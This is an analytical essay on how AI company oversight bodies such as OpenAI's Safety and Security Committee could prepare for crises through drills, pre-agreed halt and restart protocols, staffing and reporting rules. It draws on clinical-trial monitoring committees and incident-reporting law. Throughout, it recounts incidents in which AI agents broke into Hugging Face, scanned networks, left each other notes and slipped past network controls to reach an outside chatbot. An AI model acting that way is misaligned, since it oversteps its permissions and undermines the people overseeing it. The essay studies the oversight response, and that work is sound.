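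The plans OpenAI has published since July 2026 cover system testing more than drills for people. The company is building automated probes that will regularly attack its own research systems to test their defences. The incident response section doesn't mention drills, and it describes the SSC as overseeing safety without giving it a role in the response. OpenAI may hold drills that it hasn't written about. If it holds none, the committee could ask for them, since its approval right covers security practices.

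An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, committed it to develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios. Those procedures would be a good subject for an exercise that included the board. The trustees would need a different exercise, because their main power is to replace directors. They might rehearse a week in which two directors resign over a release and the remaining directors ask the trust to fill the seats by Friday.

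### How many rehearsals are enough?

The surgical data suggest that much of the benefit of working together comes within about 15 operations. If a drill helped as much as one operation, a committee would need almost four years of quarterly drills, or 15 months of monthly ones, to reach 15. But the early drills would help the most. If the benefit follows the logarithmic curve that the surgical researchers assumed, a committee that has held *n* drills has made ln *n* ÷ ln 15 of the gain between the first drill and the fifteenth.

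| Drills held | Time if quarterly | Time if monthly | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 2 months | 26% |
| 4 | 1 year | 4 months | 51% |
| 8 | 2 years | 8 months | 77% |
| 15 | 3 years 9 months | 15 months | 100% |

On these assumptions, quarterly drills would bring half the gain within a year, so a committee needn't give up on them because 15 seems far away.

The number may not transfer to directors, though. Surgeons repeat much the same task, whereas a good series of drills presents a new problem each time. Directors would also forget things between quarters. But a three-hour exercise can force more joint decisions than a routine operation does, and the airline crews in NASA's simulator had flown together for only three days. A committee could hold four exercises over a weekend when a new member joins, then one each quarter to keep in practice.

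### Relationships that last between crises

Directors can also get to know each other by dividing up their ordinary work differently. If the SSC's five members read incident reports in pairs, with two new pairs each month and one member resting, all ten possible pairs would have worked together within five months. Each pair would have to agree on what the report meant and explain it to the others, so members would learn whose judgement to trust on which subject. This is also the kind of loosely coupled work that seemed to help esports teams when the game changed.

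Relationships with staff are harder to build but probably matter more, since the SSC learns nearly everything from the company. The chair could speak every month with the head of incident response, and other members with researchers who run the tests, without executives on the call. In a randomised trial by Iyasere and colleagues, a hospital increased familiarity between nurses and junior doctors, and 74% of the nurses rated the relationship as excellent or outstanding, against 40% in the comparison group, according to Healio's *Familiarity between medical staff betters team performance, study shows* (2022). But patients' outcomes didn't differ significantly. Better relationships may likewise make staff more willing to contact the SSC without improving its decisions.

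Every member should know at least two people on the staff, because one may leave. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure a few days before the Hugging Face break-in, and a chair who had relied on him alone would have had to find a new contact during the crisis.

Outside evaluators can tell the committee things that nobody inside the company has noticed or wants to report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis of the July incident. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings that staff missed came in May and June. A committee in direct contact with the evaluators could have asked them to cover those months too. Anthropic gave its trustees something similar in April 2026, when it changed its safety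 policy so that the trust receives regular briefings, can request an external review and approves the reviewers.

Government institutes could help a committee find out whether other companies have seen the same problem. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends building networks in which technical experts and policymakers exchange information before an AI crisis. At OpenAI, Christiano would be the obvious liaison, but he recuses himself from OpenAI matters in his government post, so Kolter or Nakasone would have to take that role.

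### Staff of their own, and longer terms

Dedicated staff could maintain most of these relationships for the members. Five directors who each had to know eight people in the company would have 40 relationships to keep up in their spare time. If two full-time staff knew those eight people well, each director would need to know only those two staff. The staff could also organise the drills, read incident records every week and remember what the committee learned from members who have since left.

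The two would become a bottleneck if they filtered too much, so directors should still speak to some engineers themselves. If they are on loan from OpenAI and expect to return there, they may hesitate to tell the SSC that a vice-president's briefing was misleading. The Foundation has its own money and could hire them directly instead.

Longer terms would give members more time to learn about each other. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives "the potential for extreme events" as one reason for the trust, but trustees serve one-year terms, long enough for only four quarterly drills. Their colleagues can re-elect them, so actual turnover matters more than the formal term. Anthropic announced that the trust's newest member is Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. That experience is valuable, but he can't learn from it how the other trustees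 behave in an emergency.

Staggered terms, in which members leave at different times, involve a trade-off. Suppose all five members of a committee serve five years. If they start and finish together, a pair of members will have served together for 2.5 years on average over the term, but everyone will be new at the start. If one member is replaced each year, that average falls to 1.5 years, but the average across pairs is never below one year at any point. A body that might face a crisis at any time should probably prefer staggered terms, since a year with five newcomers could be very dangerous.

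### Keeping an emergency team in reserve

Some people have proposed teams that exist mainly to respond to crises. Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech worked on a volunteer research effort that advised governments during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Case for emergency response teams* (2022), they wrote that the effort worked only because its core members already knew each other, and that it could have been much more effective if they had trained together beforehand. This is the organisers' own impression, but it fits the first view well.

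They proposed recruiting 30 to 50 reservists with ordinary jobs, each at least 90% likely to be available at two days' notice. The team would hold exercises of 7 to 14 days every year. Between crises, a small organisation would stay legally registered, with money in the bank and managers on call, while somebody watched for emergencies. Having two experts in each speciality would make gaps less likely. A single expert would be missing in up to 10% of crises, but both would be missing in only about 1% (0.1 × 0.1) if their absences were unrelated.

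Several people took up the idea and then dropped it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere revived it as a project called Sentinel, which has one team that looks for signs of catastrophe and another that is supposed to respond. *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, his progress report, says that the detection team was doing very well and the response team less well, although the response team had held a trial run when Iran attacked Israel. Sempere was much more confident that Sentinel could detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than that it could do anything about one. Joel Becker, a donor to the project, had worried that nobody would act on warnings, and preferred to put monitoring and response in the same organization, as companies do with security.

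A reserve team for AI would also need permission to see the developer's logs, whereas volunteers can analyse a pandemic from public data. If an oversight body had already arranged access and confidentiality, volunteers could serve as extra specialists who report to that body and not to management. A team assembled at two days' notice would have been too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but could have helped decide when training should resume.

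### What rehearsals could make worse

The most obvious drawback of rehearsals is the time they take. Four half-day exercises would take each member 16 hours a year, adding 44% to the 36 hours of meetings in the middle estimate for the SSC. The committee might have to drop some routine presentations to make room. That is probably worthwhile up to a point, but members with little free time would have less of it for reading about real incidents.

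Directors could also come away from a drill too confident. Acting well for three hours, with everyone in the room and no money at stake, doesn't prove that they would act well in a real crisis in the middle of the night. The training research is mildly reassuring. Outside raters saw more improvement in teamwork than team members reported (0.80 against 0.38), so trained teams don't seem to have exaggerated their progress, although some raters may have known which teams had trained. A company could also use drills to reassure regulators while ignoring what went wrong in them. An outside assessor who reports each failure to the full board, and checks six months later whether anyone has fixed it, would make that harder.

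Drills can also teach a routine that misleads members in a new kind of crisis. If every exercise reveals a rogue model, directors will learn to halt everything at the first alarm. Some scenarios should therefore prove harmless, and in others the first explanation should be wrong. Members could also take turns asking what would have to be true for the briefing to be wrong.

Exercises with management may weaken independence too, because directors who grow friendly with executives may find it harder to refuse them. Executives would also learn which questions the committee usually asks and could prepare smoother answers. The committee can limit these risks by choosing its own facilitator, keeping the scenario secret from management and asking managers to leave before the review.

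Managers should not attend a rehearsal of a leadership dispute. OpenAI's outside directors could hold one without Altman, but a leaked script about dismissing him might start the crisis they were practising for. They could avoid this by setting the exercise at an invented company whose chief executive has misled the board. They could spend most of the afternoon on the three days after the chief executive's dismissal.

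## Remedies: protocols agreed before the crisis

By rehearsing a crisis, a committee finds out which decisions it hasn't made. It can then make many of them in advance, such as who may stop a test at three in the morning and who may restart it, and write them down as a protocol. Members who barely know each other probably gain the most from this, because they would otherwise have to negotiate these points during the emergency.

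### What to settle in advance

An oversight body can settle six things without knowing what the crisis will be:

1. Which events trigger a response. A tired engineer should be able to recognise them, so "an agent reached the internet without permission" is a better trigger than "serious misalignment".
2. Who must be told, by whom and how soon.
3. Who may stop the activity alone, without asking anyone first.
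4. What happens by default if nobody answers or the members can't agree.
5. How many members must take part for a decision to count (the quorum).
6. Who may approve a restart, and on what evidence.

Stopping and restarting need different rules, because a mistaken halt usually costs much less than a mistaken restart. Suppose a six-hour pause costs the company $200,000 and an escaped agent would do $20 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1% (200,000 ÷ 20,000,000), so it makes sense to let one person order a pause. A restart can usually wait until several people have looked at the evidence. For the same reason, work should stay paused until someone with the authority to restart it does so.

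Quorum rules can cause trouble for a part-time body. If each of five members can be reached within an hour with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least three is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Treating members' availability as independent is optimistic, because a public holiday or a night-time alarm makes everyone harder to reach at once. The table therefore also shows a bad night, when each member's chance of being reached falls to 0.4.

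| Who must be reached within the hour | Ordinary chance (0.7 each) | Bad night (0.4 each) |
|---|---|---|
| All five members | 17% | 1% |
| Any three of the five | 84% | 32% |
| At least one of two named delegates | 91% | 64% |
| At least one of three named delegates | 97% | 78% |

A committee that needs three votes to halt anything would fail to act within the hour in about two-thirds of night-time crises. If it had two delegates who could each order a halt alone, it would fail in about one-third. Choosing delegates in different time zones and asking them not to travel at the same time could reduce failures further.

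If one delegate halts work, it would be safer to keep the halt in force until a quorum of the committee lifts it, and to require the committee to meet within a fixed time. Because one delegate might overreact, managers may want the halt to lapse unless the full committee confirms it within a day or two. But then work would restart if too few members attended to form a quorum.

### OpenAI's new rules for its staff

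OpenAI rewrote its response rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring system detects something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to its technical report, OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the page.

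The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the on-call staff looked for a reason to stop the hacking test and found none that convinced them. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alarm was false to let the test continue. The alarm was correct, because an agent was scanning the network, but responders who thought scanning was normal in a hacking test might still have called it false. The rule works only if "false" means that the behaviour didn't happen, so an alarm about behaviour that happened but is probably harmless can't be called false.

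The severity levels and decision rights were less complete when OpenAI described them in August. It was still developing the triggers, which would include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security. For training runs, it planned separate thresholds for problems that need immediate containment, those it can fix during the run and those it must fix before the next one. It also promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, but the August plan doesn't specify which role would make each decision.

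### The rules in use

A real test came on Sunday 20 September, when an agent training on a search task found a gap in how OpenAI's systems looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI needed 2.5 hours to stop the run (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

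If the 30-minute rule applied, the pause should have come within about 50 minutes of the agent's first question (15 + 3 + 30 = 48). The system may not have rated the alert as severe, or the responders may have hesitated, or they may have decided in time but had trouble shutting the run down. Each of these problems would need a different fix. After the run was shut down, OpenAI was more cautious than it had been in July, and kept training and evaluation of its most capable models paused until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

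OpenAI has since made it easier to carry out a halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the control system breaks down, the output stops too. This removes most of the mechanical delay, but people can still take two hours to decide. One kind of event no longer requires a human decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that if monitoring detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, the work now stops automatically while the system pages the security team.

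### What is left to the committee

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets rules for staff that cover a model's whole life, from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. That leaves open when the SSC is told about a severe alert and whether it has any say in a restart.

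The same gap exists in OpenAI's rules for publicly disclosing incidents, which it announced in September. Any employee may propose a case for disclosure. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases take longer. Employees who think the company has wrongly withheld a case can take it to senior leadership (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Employees who distrust senior leadership would need a route to the SSC.

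The committee could fill these gaps with a page of its own rules. The right-hand column of the table gives one possible version.

| Question | OpenAI's rule for staff | A matching rule for the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response? | A probable breach of a critical security boundary, with a longer list in development | Any severe alert that staff can't show to be false within 30 minutes |
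| Who hears, and when? | Three teams, by page, at any hour | The two delegates within two hours and the other members by the next morning, with the responders' own log attached |
| Who may stop work alone? | The responders who were paged | Either delegate |
| What if nobody answers? | Automatic shutdown, still planned in August | The activity stays paused |
| Who approves a restart? | A role that OpenAI promised to specify | Three members, after speaking to at least one responder |

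The log matters because an executive's summary might leave out what the responders didn't understand. Waiting for three members would rarely delay a restart by more than a day or two.

Anthropic has given its outside overseers a more definite role in some decisions. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer had to send any decision that a model's safeguards were adequate, along with the evidence, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The policy didn't require either body to agree. It also named three emergencies to prepare for: having to pause training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe weakness in a released model. The briefings and external reviews that Anthropic added for the trust in 2026 make the trustees better informed, but are better suited to a review over weeks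 than to an overnight decision.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning tests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, and it aims to tell governments about any serious risk to the public that it hasn't dealt with. Like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document mainly covers what a model can do, so a company needs further rules for responding when a model actually does something dangerous.

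### Committees that can stop a clinical trial

Medical researchers have decades of experience with part-time experts who may have to recommend stopping an expensive trial at short notice. A large drug trial usually has a data monitoring committee of perhaps three to seven outsiders, most of them doctors and statisticians with full-time jobs elsewhere. They meet every few months to review results that are hidden from the patients, the doctors treating them and usually the company paying for the trial. If patients are coming to harm, or one treatment is already clearly better, the committee can recommend stopping the trial.

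Before the trial starts, the members and the sponsor agree on a charter. It sets out how often the members meet, what counts as a quorum, who prepares their data and how they deliver a recommendation. It also contains statistical rules for stopping the trial, because repeated testing produces false alarms. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of showing a difference anyway. If the committee tests five times as the results build up, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%.

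A common solution, named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, is to demand overwhelming evidence early and relax the standard later. For five equally spaced looks, the p-value has to fall below these thresholds:

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value needed to stop | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.041 |

These thresholds keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. They guide the committee without binding it, so members can also weigh side effects or results from other trials. But members who want to depart from the thresholds have to explain why, and nobody can quietly move them after seeing the results.

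A stopping rule agreed in advance helped the board monitoring the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. In the 1980s, American doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. The trial's designers had planned to test only whether the drugs saved lives, but before seeing any results, the board asked for a rule for stopping if they caused harm. In April 1989 it recommended ending the trial of these two drugs, and the organisers agreed. The final count showed that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The board's decision went against what most specialists believed, and having agreed the rule beforehand made it much easier to defend.

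In March 2019, the drug company Biogen ended two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after an independent monitoring committee applied a rule for detecting hopeless trials and found that neither was likely to succeed. The rule combined data from both trials, assuming that the drug would work about equally well in each. When the remaining data came in, one trial appeared to show a modest benefit and the other didn't. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 2021, although its outside advisers had voted against it, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. People still disagree about whether stopping the trials was a mistake or the apparent benefit was due to chance. Either way, the committee had followed its rule, and the trouble came from the rule's assumption that the drug would perform similarly in both trials.

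The SSC has more power than these committees because it can require a halt, while they can usually only make recommendations. But its information is probably worse. A monitoring committee gets its figures from a statistician who is independent of the sponsor's managers, and it discusses them in a closed session. The SSC could copy this by having an analyst on the Foundation's payroll prepare a confidential report directly from the incident records.

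The statistical rules are harder to copy because a trial has one main outcome, chosen in advance, and a comparison group. There may be neither when an AI agent does something strange on a server. A rule for AI could still use counts, such as requiring a review whenever monitoring confirms three boundary violations in a training run, but somebody would have to choose the number with little data to support it.

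### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now give AI developers deadlines for reporting incidents to governments. None of them sets a deadline for telling the board.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | What directors must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | Reports from the company's anonymous whistleblowing channel, at least once a quarter |
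| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | The state | No incident notice |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No incident notice, but the company must assign oversight of severe risks, for instance to a board committee |

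California's quarterly rule comes closest, but it depends on an employee using the whistleblowing channel. If an employee had reported a concern on 27 June 2026, the directors might not have received the report until late September.

The July incident may also have fallen outside some of these rules. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not in tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test qualifies. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI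 never did with the research model responsible for most of the attack.

Legal deadlines can still help directors indirectly. A company's lawyers are unlikely to want to send a report to a state government before the board has seen it, so a 72-hour deadline may also get the news to directors within three days. An oversight body could ensure this by requiring the company to send it every such report no later than the government receives it. The body would also need to hear about incidents the company judges not reportable, because that judgement may be wrong.

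### Rules that are missing, vague or easy to change

No list of triggers will cover everything. Before May 2026, few people would have thought to write "agents leave each other notes in a software store" into an incident plan. A catch-all trigger helps, such as letting any two responders declare an incident without categorizing it. Rules about who may decide still apply when the incident is unforeseen, just as fire services use the same command system for wildfires and floods.

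A trigger can also be too vague to use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "critical" for hacking if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" without human help. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports one expert's view that, on a plain reading, the models involved in the July incident had already met this standard, but it also notes that the wording leaves room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions about this. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the thresholds dated from 2023, when models that could meet them were hypothetical.

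A bigger gap in the framework was that its April 2025 version described safeguards for models at the "high" level but none for models at the next level up, "critical". OpenAI was supposed to add those before any model reached that level. That same year, a critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to critical capabilities. It still hadn't almost 16 months after publishing the framework, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the critical level.

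The framework did include one instruction for this situation, which was to pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a commitment to pause a model's development at the critical level until the company had worked out further protections. OpenAI paused some of its training, the first time it had done so over safety. So even an incomplete framework had some effect, because it set a default in advance. But the company then had to invent the protections while it was still training and testing the model they were for. On 18 August, OpenAI's safety lead Mia Glaese said it was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and Astra was on sale 16 days later.

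Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them, although the framework was meant to supply them. The safeguards may have been good. They included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. But people who choose a standard when they can already see which models would pass it are much like a drug company that picks its threshold after looking at the results.

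OpenAI has changed its practice faster than its framework, which it promised in August to revise. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that a framework to codify this was in progress. The November document goes further by describing current practice, in which a model must pass a safety review before each new stage and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. These are improvements, although a company can change a description of its own practice at any time.

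The law also does little to keep the older promises in place. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the EU code. Violating this framework can bring penalties in California, but according to Not For Private Gain, it omits the commitment to stop development at the critical level and applies mostly to models that outsiders can use. OpenAI can therefore more easily rewrite the older, stricter document, and the 2025 version of that document already allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

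Changing a rule in the middle of a crisis can be reasonable, since the rule may be wrong, as the aducanumab committee's may have been. To avoid leaving that choice to the managers who want to launch, an oversight body could require its own vote on any change that loosens a safety rule while a decision under that rule is pending. It could also require written reasons and a short delay before the change takes effect. The SSC's approval right probably extends that far.
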